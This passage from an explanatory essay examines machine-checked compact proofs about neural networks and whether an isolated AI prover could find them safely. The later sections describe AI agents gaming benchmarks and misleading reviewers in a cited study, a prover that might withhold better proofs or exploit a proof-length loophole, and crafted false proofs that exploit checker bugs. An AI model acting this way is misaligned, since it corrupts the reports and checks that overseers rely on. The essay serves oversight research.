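A more serious flaw emerged three days later. With AI assistance, Ramana Kumar had produced and published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a bug in the kernel. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives the timeline in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement from which anything follows, and reported it. The developers released a fix an hour later.

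This bug also got past the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have the bug, but according to Lean's notes, Kumar built a proof that exploited both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. The notes also describe another kernel bug that nanoda did share, though the developers believe a third checker would have caught it. Then in September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a very short false proof with blue checkmarks beside it. That flaw was in supporting code outside the kernel.

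These false proofs were built to exploit a flaw. A researcher who formalizes Q in good faith is very unlikely to hit such a flaw by accident, and far more likely to make an ordinary mistake on paper that Lean would catch. The risk is greater when the proof comes from a system that searches for anything the checker will accept. Running several independent checkers helps, since a false proof then has to pass all of them, but Kumar's example shows that this can happen.

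### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a particular statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what the author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

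The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* list three ways a statement can fail to express what was intended. Its assumptions may be impossible to satisfy, in which case anything follows from them. It may be weaker than what the mathematician claims, or stronger than what is true of the intended object. A compact proof could easily go wrong in the first way. If someone simplified Q by assuming that the attention table has rank exactly one, the theorem might be correct, but it would cover none of the 151 trained models, whose tables are only close to rank one.

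Such mismatches are common. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project, FormalMATH, in which 60.7% of the well-formed Lean statements failed a check of their meaning. Buzzard examined OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of which came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might assume so.

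People can catch these errors if the statement is short enough to read. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes this point with Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very long proof and a very short statement. But Buzzard reports that in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what the theorem means. He says he has met nobody who claims to have checked the hardest definitions.

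The four-number theorem is much closer to Fermat's. Its statement would need a definition of a one-layer transformer, a list of about 8,300 weights, and the claim that the transformer picks the maximum on at least a given fraction of inputs. Tools can help with longer statements. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each assumption of a Lean theorem next to the matching phrase in the written paper, so the author can confirm each one without reading the Lean proof. It also marks assumptions missing from the paper.

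### A correct theorem with the wrong explanation

Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the argument the author wrote. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof.

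They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives, for example, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Their complaint is that it doesn't vouch for the written argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, harder even than deciding whether a program will ever stop. (That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an author from confirming one particular statement.)

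This matters more for compact proofs than for most mathematics, because their length and the tightness of their bounds are supposed to measure how good an explanation of the network is. But they only measure the method that C and Q use. If an AI system translated a researcher's explanation into Lean and silently replaced a weak step with a better one, the bound would still hold, and the researcher's explanation would seem better than it is. Detecting the change would require comparing the formal proof with the original explanation, which proof kernels don't do.

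### Accuracy is not safety

Even if a machine confirms that the four-number model is right on at least 95.3% of inputs, the theorem assumes that every input is equally likely. If some sequences are up to r times as likely in use, the error rate could be up to r times as high as the proof allows. With r = 10, the guaranteed accuracy drops from 95.3% to 53%, and it reaches zero when r is about 21.

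A prover who knows how people will use the model can do better by reweighting the groups of inputs to match. But Gross and colleagues warn that the bound may be poor if the new distribution is far from uniform, because the proof's computation may have gone to the wrong groups.

Deciding what to prove is a further problem for language models. Filan described to Gross two problems that Filan considers the really difficult ones in AI safety. A model might do something catastrophic on some future input that is hard to find, or it might learn to produce answers that only look good. He didn't see how a tight bound on a model's error on its training data would help with either.

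Gross suggested proving something about a much broader set of inputs. The theorem might cover all sequences up to a certain length, and count an output as acceptable if a second model, when prompted, classifies it as not dangerous. He conceded that this is a very weak proxy for safety that nobody should rely on as a definition. But he argued that if the proof were short enough, people could learn from it whether the first model's outputs pass this test because they are harmless or because of some trick. In his view, the more compact a proof is, the less the exact choice of theorem matters.

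The argument assumes that a short explanation of one property carries over to related ones, which Gross presented as a general trend or hypothesis. Filan objected that the best explanation of a very capable AI would have to include that it is thinking hard about how to get what it wants. Gross answered that a compact proof would then give us a far better understanding of how such optimizers work than we have now. This made Filan "way more pessimistic" about anyone getting a compact proof, because so much seemed to follow from having one, and Gross thought his pessimism was warranted.

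The experiments on small models provide little evidence for or against the hypothesis. The four-number proofs left out some of the most obvious facts about how the model works because those facts did not improve the bound. A proof about a weak proxy could likewise omit the mechanism that matters for safety.

Broadening the inputs also does little to rule out rare catastrophes if the theorem is still about an average. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and a single catastrophic prompt among them would change the average too little for any realistic bound to exclude it. To rule out such prompts, the theorem would have to state that no input leads to a bad output.

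### The browser that never prints by itself

Gross gave Filan an example of how much such an absolute statement can achieve. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code in the browser could make it print, so this seemingly trivial guarantee also rules out every attack of that sort. Gross added that showing unwanted printing to be very rare would not be enough, because the attacker chooses the input.

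The example shows why one might want real proofs, but it relies on a special feature of browsers: anyone who can run arbitrary code can do everything the browser can, including printing. The equivalent for a language model isn't obvious. A model that gives subtly bad advice may never do anything that a simple rule forbids.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for proofs of this kind. Under the plan, an AI system would come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

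In these terms, the four-number proof has almost no world model, only a list of equally likely inputs. Its specification is a limited property written by hand. That is level 3 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale from 0 to 7, where level 7 would cover everything humans might want in every context. Its verification is stronger, since a machine-checked version would reach level 9 out of 10, a bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold. Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and understand. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because people need only understand the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. Gross would presumably still want level 10, since he hopes to learn from the proofs.

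Even a correct proof can give little assurance of safety if the world model might be wrong. Suppose the world model has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at each step. A proof that covers 1,000 steps then justifies only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, confidence that the system will stay safe in reality, according to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues.

They acknowledge that specifications are hard to write. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Any simpler proxy for harm is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. They reply in part that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates disagree. They also list narrower goals they consider achievable soon, such as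 a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

### Can anyone formalize the properties that matter?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even whether a faulty transistor might stop the computer. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so flawless code would still leave about 80% of the risk.

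Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Nobody has the data needed to start such a simulation either. A Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expects the same difficulty with most of the threats people worry about, because they involve AI systems interacting with human beings.

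In a reply posted with the essay, a reader argues that Dickson attacks a claim Dalrymple and colleagues didn't make. They proposed synthesizers that cannot produce *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulation of bodies. This seems fair, but a list doesn't protect against dangerous sequences that nobody has thought to include, and new pathogens are a large part of what worries Dickson. The narrow theorem is provable because it leaves out the harder problem of unlisted sequences.

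Hatfield-Dodds makes the related objection that introducing a world model only moves the problem, because the developer then has to convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues could reply that a written model at least lets critics see the assumptions, though those assumptions may still be false.

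One way to avoid modeling the world is to choose tasks that are already mathematical. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an automated method for turning the algorithm a trained network has learned into Python code. In a toy example, his team then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. As with the AI-written programs that Gross would rather verify, the guarantee covers only the code. Establishing how closely the original network follows the code would require a compact proof.

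The field's largest public programme has since moved in a similar direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, aiming to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind mathematically verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026, Ammann set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme shifted £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and chose cybersecurity as its first application, because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and AI was advancing faster than expected. Ammann doesn't present this as a concession to the critics, but secure software is much closer to the kind of problem Dickson agrees formal methods can handle.

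The plan still includes physical systems and neural networks, and Ammann expects AI to produce many proofs about them. As that happens, she argues, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and the assumptions around them, so the programme is also funding tools that help humans audit both. Another open problem she lists is that a regulator who receives a flawless proof of the right theorem from a company still needs good reason to believe that it is about the system the company is actually running.

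## Can the search for proofs be handed to a narrow AI system and run safely?

Proof length does not count the work of finding the proof, so a search for compact proofs can use as much computation as is available. This makes the search well suited to automation. Filan described to Gross a version in which developers turn compact proofs about GPT-4 into a benchmark and train another model to score well on it. In his October 2024 slides for Topos Institute, Gross asked whether people could build a trustworthy automated system for explaining models if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow. How much they would need to trust the AI depends on which parts of the job it does.

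### Six steps from theorem to explanation

| Step | How people can check the result | Knowledge it takes | Freedom it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the theorem | Slowly, by human judgment | Broad: what people want from the network | Only proposing text |
| Form an interpretation | Indirectly, through the bound it leads to | Narrow for arithmetic, perhaps broad for language | Experiments on a copy of the network |
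| Design C | Quickly, once Q has a proof | Programming and linear algebra | A sealed-off computer |
| Prove Q | Quickly, with a proof assistant | Mathematics | A proof assistant and its library |
| Run C | Quickly, by running it again | None | None |
| Explain the result | Slowly, by human judgment | Broad: the network and the readers | Writing text that people will read |

Proving Q is the easiest step to hand over. If the AI makes a mistake, the proof assistant rejects the proof and the only loss is computing time. Running C doesn't need an AI.

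Designing C is harder, but Gross's method already resembles a search. He told Filan that he first set a limit on proof length, for example that it should grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size. He then looked at each part of the network in turn and asked how much of its variation he could capture by splitting the inputs into as many cases as the limit allowed. A machine could try thousands of such splits, but it would need a score to optimize, because even the trivial proof is sound.

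Nobody has to judge the interpretation directly, even though interpretation looks like the step that most needs human judgment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations from any source, which could include a guess. It is uncertain how much knowledge an AI needs to come up with a good explanation. If finding short proofs is "understanding-complete", as Gross believes, a system that writes short proofs about a language model may need to understand much of what the language model has learned.

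There is no such test for choosing the theorem or explaining the result. To do either job well, an AI needs to know what people care about and how they are likely to misread things. A cautious developer might prefer that it not know this.

### An untrusted prover and a trusted checker

Lecture notes from MIT compare a proof in Lean to a cryptographic certificate, because the recipient can check either one without trusting the sender. In a compact-proof system, the prover would receive a network's weights, a formal definition of the network and the statement Q that C never returns too high a bound. It would return C and a proof of Q. A separate, much simpler program would confirm that Q hadn't changed, check the proof, run C and count the operations. People could then see whether the proof passed, how tight the bound is and how long the proof is. The prover could push the bound above the network's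 true performance only if the checker had a bug or the theorem was misstated.

Nothing in this exchange requires the prover to browse the web, send messages or talk to anyone. Working systems for ordinary mathematics already run in much this way. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, describe a public service that completes proofs in Lean. Each AI agent works in its own container, with no internet access, and sees only its own copy of the project and a read-only mathematics library. When it submits a file, a program called Comparator rebuilds the original statements in a fresh project and confirms that they are unchanged. It rejects any gaps or unapproved axioms, then replays the proof in Lean's kernel. (The isolation has one opening, a retrieval service with outside access that helps agents search. A stricter version could search a local copy instead.)

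An optimizer would still find a loophole in the way Gross and colleagues measure length, because they don't count Q. An AI could run the four-number model on every input, find that it is right 99.92% of the time, and write a C that compares the weights it receives with a stored copy. C would return 0.9992 if they match and 0 otherwise. This C takes almost no work to run and its bound is perfectly tight, but Q now has to establish the 99.92% for the stored weights, so the whole brute-force calculation has moved into Q. An automated system would therefore also have to count the time it takes to check Q.

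That time may be long even for a proof written in good faith. Gross told Filan that checking time in proof assistants often grows much faster than the size of the program. One estimate in his doctoral thesis was over 4,000 millennia. He blames the software more than the mathematics. By his rough count, between zero and two engineers had worked on Rocq's speed in about 40 years, so he expects easy improvements remain.

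The checker also gives no information about proofs the AI didn't submit. If the AI's best submitted bound is 30%, the network may be hard to explain, the AI may be a weak prover, or it may have withheld a better proof. People could compare several unrelated provers, but a poor bound would still not be firm evidence that no short explanation exists.

A model could write thousands of correct proofs and still misbehave once someone gives it internet access or a different job, so it has to stay isolated however good its record is. Even then, the explanation step weakens the isolation, because many different proofs and descriptions will pass the same check, and an AI that chooses which ones people read has some influence over what they believe.

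### A narrow system that extracts programs

MIPS, the narrowest system to automate part of this work, used no language model. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Opening the AI black box*. It is the method from Tegmark's talk for turning what a network has learned into Python code. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

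MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights in ways that don't affect the network's behavior and examines the hidden states, which often fall into tight clusters or onto a regular grid. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, MIPS can replace it with 1, 2, 4 or 5, because each value is 1.5 times the corresponding whole number, plus 0.2. Finally, it searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce each update and puts them into a Python loop.

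On 62 small tasks, such as adding binary numbers or summing the last few items in a list, MIPS produced a perfect program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. That comparison dates from January 2024 and has little bearing on current models. For binary addition, MIPS rediscovered the standard method of carrying a digit. The team proved that program correct by hand, using the verification tool Dafny.

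One of the failed tasks was reporting the largest number so far, which is closely related to Max-of-K. Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to noise in the hidden states and to networks that store information as continuous quantities. Both are normal in larger networks. Michaud and colleagues had also excluded any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly.

An extracted program could serve as the idealized model in a compact proof, like the one Wu and colleagues built for group operations. But MIPS gets clean programs partly by choosing which network to explain, whereas a compact proof usually has to cover a network someone else trained.

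### General models have overtaken the specialists

In 2024, it was reasonable to expect a specialized system to write the proofs, because Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had just reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains how it works. Its network first learned to imitate the steps in human-written Lean proofs. To prove something new, it builds a tree of partial proofs, one step at a time. When a step splits the goal into several subgoals, AlphaProof starts with the one that looks hardest, since the proof isn't finished until that one is. It also improves through reinforcement learning, even while working on a single problem.

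Its successor, AlphaProof Nexus, uses agents based on Google's general-purpose Gemini models (*Quo Vadis?*, 2026). In May 2026, Nexus solved nine of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to the timeline kept by Lean FRO, the nonprofit behind Lean. Ganguly and colleagues report that a basic loop, in which a model wrote a proof, read Lean's response and tried again, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest.

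*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such a loop can prove. The h1 system gives a general model quick access to Lean and keeps it working without telling it how to break up the problem. One test used 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already solved. AlphaProof had proved 50 of them in Lean, and a later DeepMind system had proved 66. h1 proved 78 with GPT-5.6 Sol. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, it proved 50 for an estimated 30 cents or less per problem. h1 also settled eight open problems. Its accepted proofs took up to 95 hours of work and were up to 7,124 lines long.

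Results on programs are closer to what Q requires. Eureka, which uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with no special training for proofs, solved 188 of 189 tasks on one program verification test. A prover trained for such work had solved 68.8%. On another test, Eureka received only a specification and had to write the program and prove it correct, much as a prover would have to write C and then prove Q. It solved all 77 tasks. These comparisons show only that the best provers available now are mostly general models, not that special training is useless, because the models also differ in size and age.

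Eureka did worse at university-level probability, mainly on statements about objects that Lean's main library doesn't yet define. It proved 243 of those 336 statements, compared with 111 of the 114 that used existing definitions. An AI that had to prove Q without a good formal definition of attention might struggle in the same way, so tools like TorchLean could matter as much as a better prover.

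This weakens the case for a prover that is safe because it knows little. A developer could settle for a specialized prover, which may be good enough for the modest algebra in the existing soundness arguments. Alternatively, the developer could give a general model a narrow job. The model would still know about people and computers, but the container would limit what it could do with that knowledge. Models with downloadable weights suit this arrangement because the developer can run them on an isolated machine. Ganguly and colleagues could also record the full text of the model's reasoning, whereas companies that sell access to closed models provide at most a summary.

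Strong provers can also help people choose theorems. Moalla and colleagues' system produced short disproofs of several conjectures that someone had misstated in Lean, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing condition. Asking an AI to refute a statement before anyone tries to prove it would catch some mistakes, but it wouldn't catch a true statement about the wrong thing.

### Translating a textbook

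Gross and Agrawal's start-up, Theorem, has tested how much human effort machine-checked proofs about software still need. In February 2026, Theorem's *lf-lean* reported that AI systems, with some human help, had translated all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean and proved that each translation matches the original. The AI systems did 97% of the statements alone. Six very hard statements blocked most of the rest, and people solved them by hand in about 15 hours. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years without AI.

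A program derived the definition of "correct" for each of the 1,276 statements from the Rocq source, so people only had to review that program once instead of writing each definition by hand. Compact proofs have a similar advantage because the claim that C never exceeds the true score has the same form for every network, and only the definition of the network and the task changes.

Defining a correct translation still took care. A reversible mapping between the original and the translation isn't enough, because any two true statements have one, so "True" would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem's version therefore requires the statements to match part by part. The grader also prevents an AI from introducing a contradiction. If the original leaves the real numbers abstract, an AI could otherwise define them as an empty set in the translation, keep the axiom that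 they aren't empty, and use the contradiction to prove anything.

Models did badly when they had to translate a statement together with everything it depended on. Each extra dependency cut the number of successes by about a factor of three, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. Theorem solved this by letting models treat finished pieces as given. This loses nothing in software, where the pieces fit together exactly. But the layers of a neural network fit together only approximately, so a prover that worked layer by layer would face the same growing error bounds that stopped Ladner and Althoff.

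The proofs are also very long. About 6,000 lines of statements needed roughly 215,000 lines of proof, after removing duplicates. Gross (2026) acknowledged in a forum post, *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, that "more compact solutions are possible". A Q that long would far exceed the list of 8,300 weights in the four-number model, which is another reason to stop treating Q's length as negligible when a machine writes it.

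Research mathematics points the same way on effort. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls an estimate from 2005 that it takes 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. Supposing that a page of research takes 20 times as long, he puts OpenAI's 166-page paper at 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI took 17 hours. (The comparison sets human labor against elapsed time on an unknown number of machines, but the gap is enormous either way.)

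### Work with a score and work without one

Interpreting the network and choosing the theorem are research, and the evidence on whether AI can automate research depends heavily on whether the work has a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, invented training methods, tried them on small open models and kept improving their scores. Their best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen.

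The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a task with no such score, picking the better of two AI safety research proposals. It used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, though with so few pairs each result is uncertain by about 10 points. The researchers found the task hard too, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before they discussed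 the proposals with each other.

Compact proofs would move interpretation from the second kind of task to the first, because explanations would be judged by the proof's bound and length instead of by opinion. Agents can already produce the explanations. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that proposes competing explanations of a model's feature and tests them on specially written prompts. It did better than labeling each feature in a single attempt. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that agents could already run interpretability experiments and that the bottleneck had become reviewing and trusting their work. Checking a proof would replace part of that review.

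It would also rule out most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues found. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), some for more than one kind of cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope that random variation would raise its score, but running the same C again gives the same bound, apart from rounding. In ten, the training data imitated the benchmark, but a theorem about every possible input has no test set to imitate. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. A proof checker ignores what an agent says about its work, but an AI could still mislead people who read its explanation of the proof.

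When Chen and colleagues removed internet access in one test, performance didn't noticeably fall, whereas removing a prepared survey of earlier research did hurt. They ran each condition only once, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a prover with a good offline library might not need the internet.

An agent can work steadily toward a better score only if small improvements change the score. Bounds on networks often don't change gradually, as the all-or-nothing results for group operations showed, and every bound so far for a whole language model is vacuous. An agent that improved its explanation of a language model from poor to mediocre would see no change in the bound. It could instead optimize something that changes more gradually, such as the size of a crosscoder's interactions, but it could improve that measure without getting closer to a useful proof.

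Explaining the finished proof remains a separate job. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) builds on a theorem that the system AxiomProver proved in Lean by itself, and it reports that the machine's proof didn't resemble the published one. The mathematicians had to digest the code, work out the ideas behind it and write a new account. Nearly all of the content of a compact proof is error terms, so readers would probably have even more to discard.

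### No AI-written compact proofs so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an AI-written compact proof about a trained network. The nearest attempt is *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, a project described on the research-funding site Manifund and planned for August to November 2026. The team wants several general models to discover theorems about attention and prove them in Lean, starting with how many attention heads a transformer needs to represent a given logical function. Such theorems concern what any set of weights could do, so they give no bound on a particular network. If the project fails, the team thinks the most likely reason is that the problem is too hard for current systems, which may need so much expert guidance that people would do as well without them.

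A fairly simple direct test would be to give an isolated AI system the weights of a small network, a formal definition of the network and the general soundness statement, then compare its bounds with the ones people found. The four-number task has the best baselines, but the paper has been public since 2024, so a model might remember the cubic proof. Modular addition would be a better test because there is a wide gap between the proved error bounds and the actual errors. An AI that closed much of that gap would have found something about the network that human interpreters had missed.
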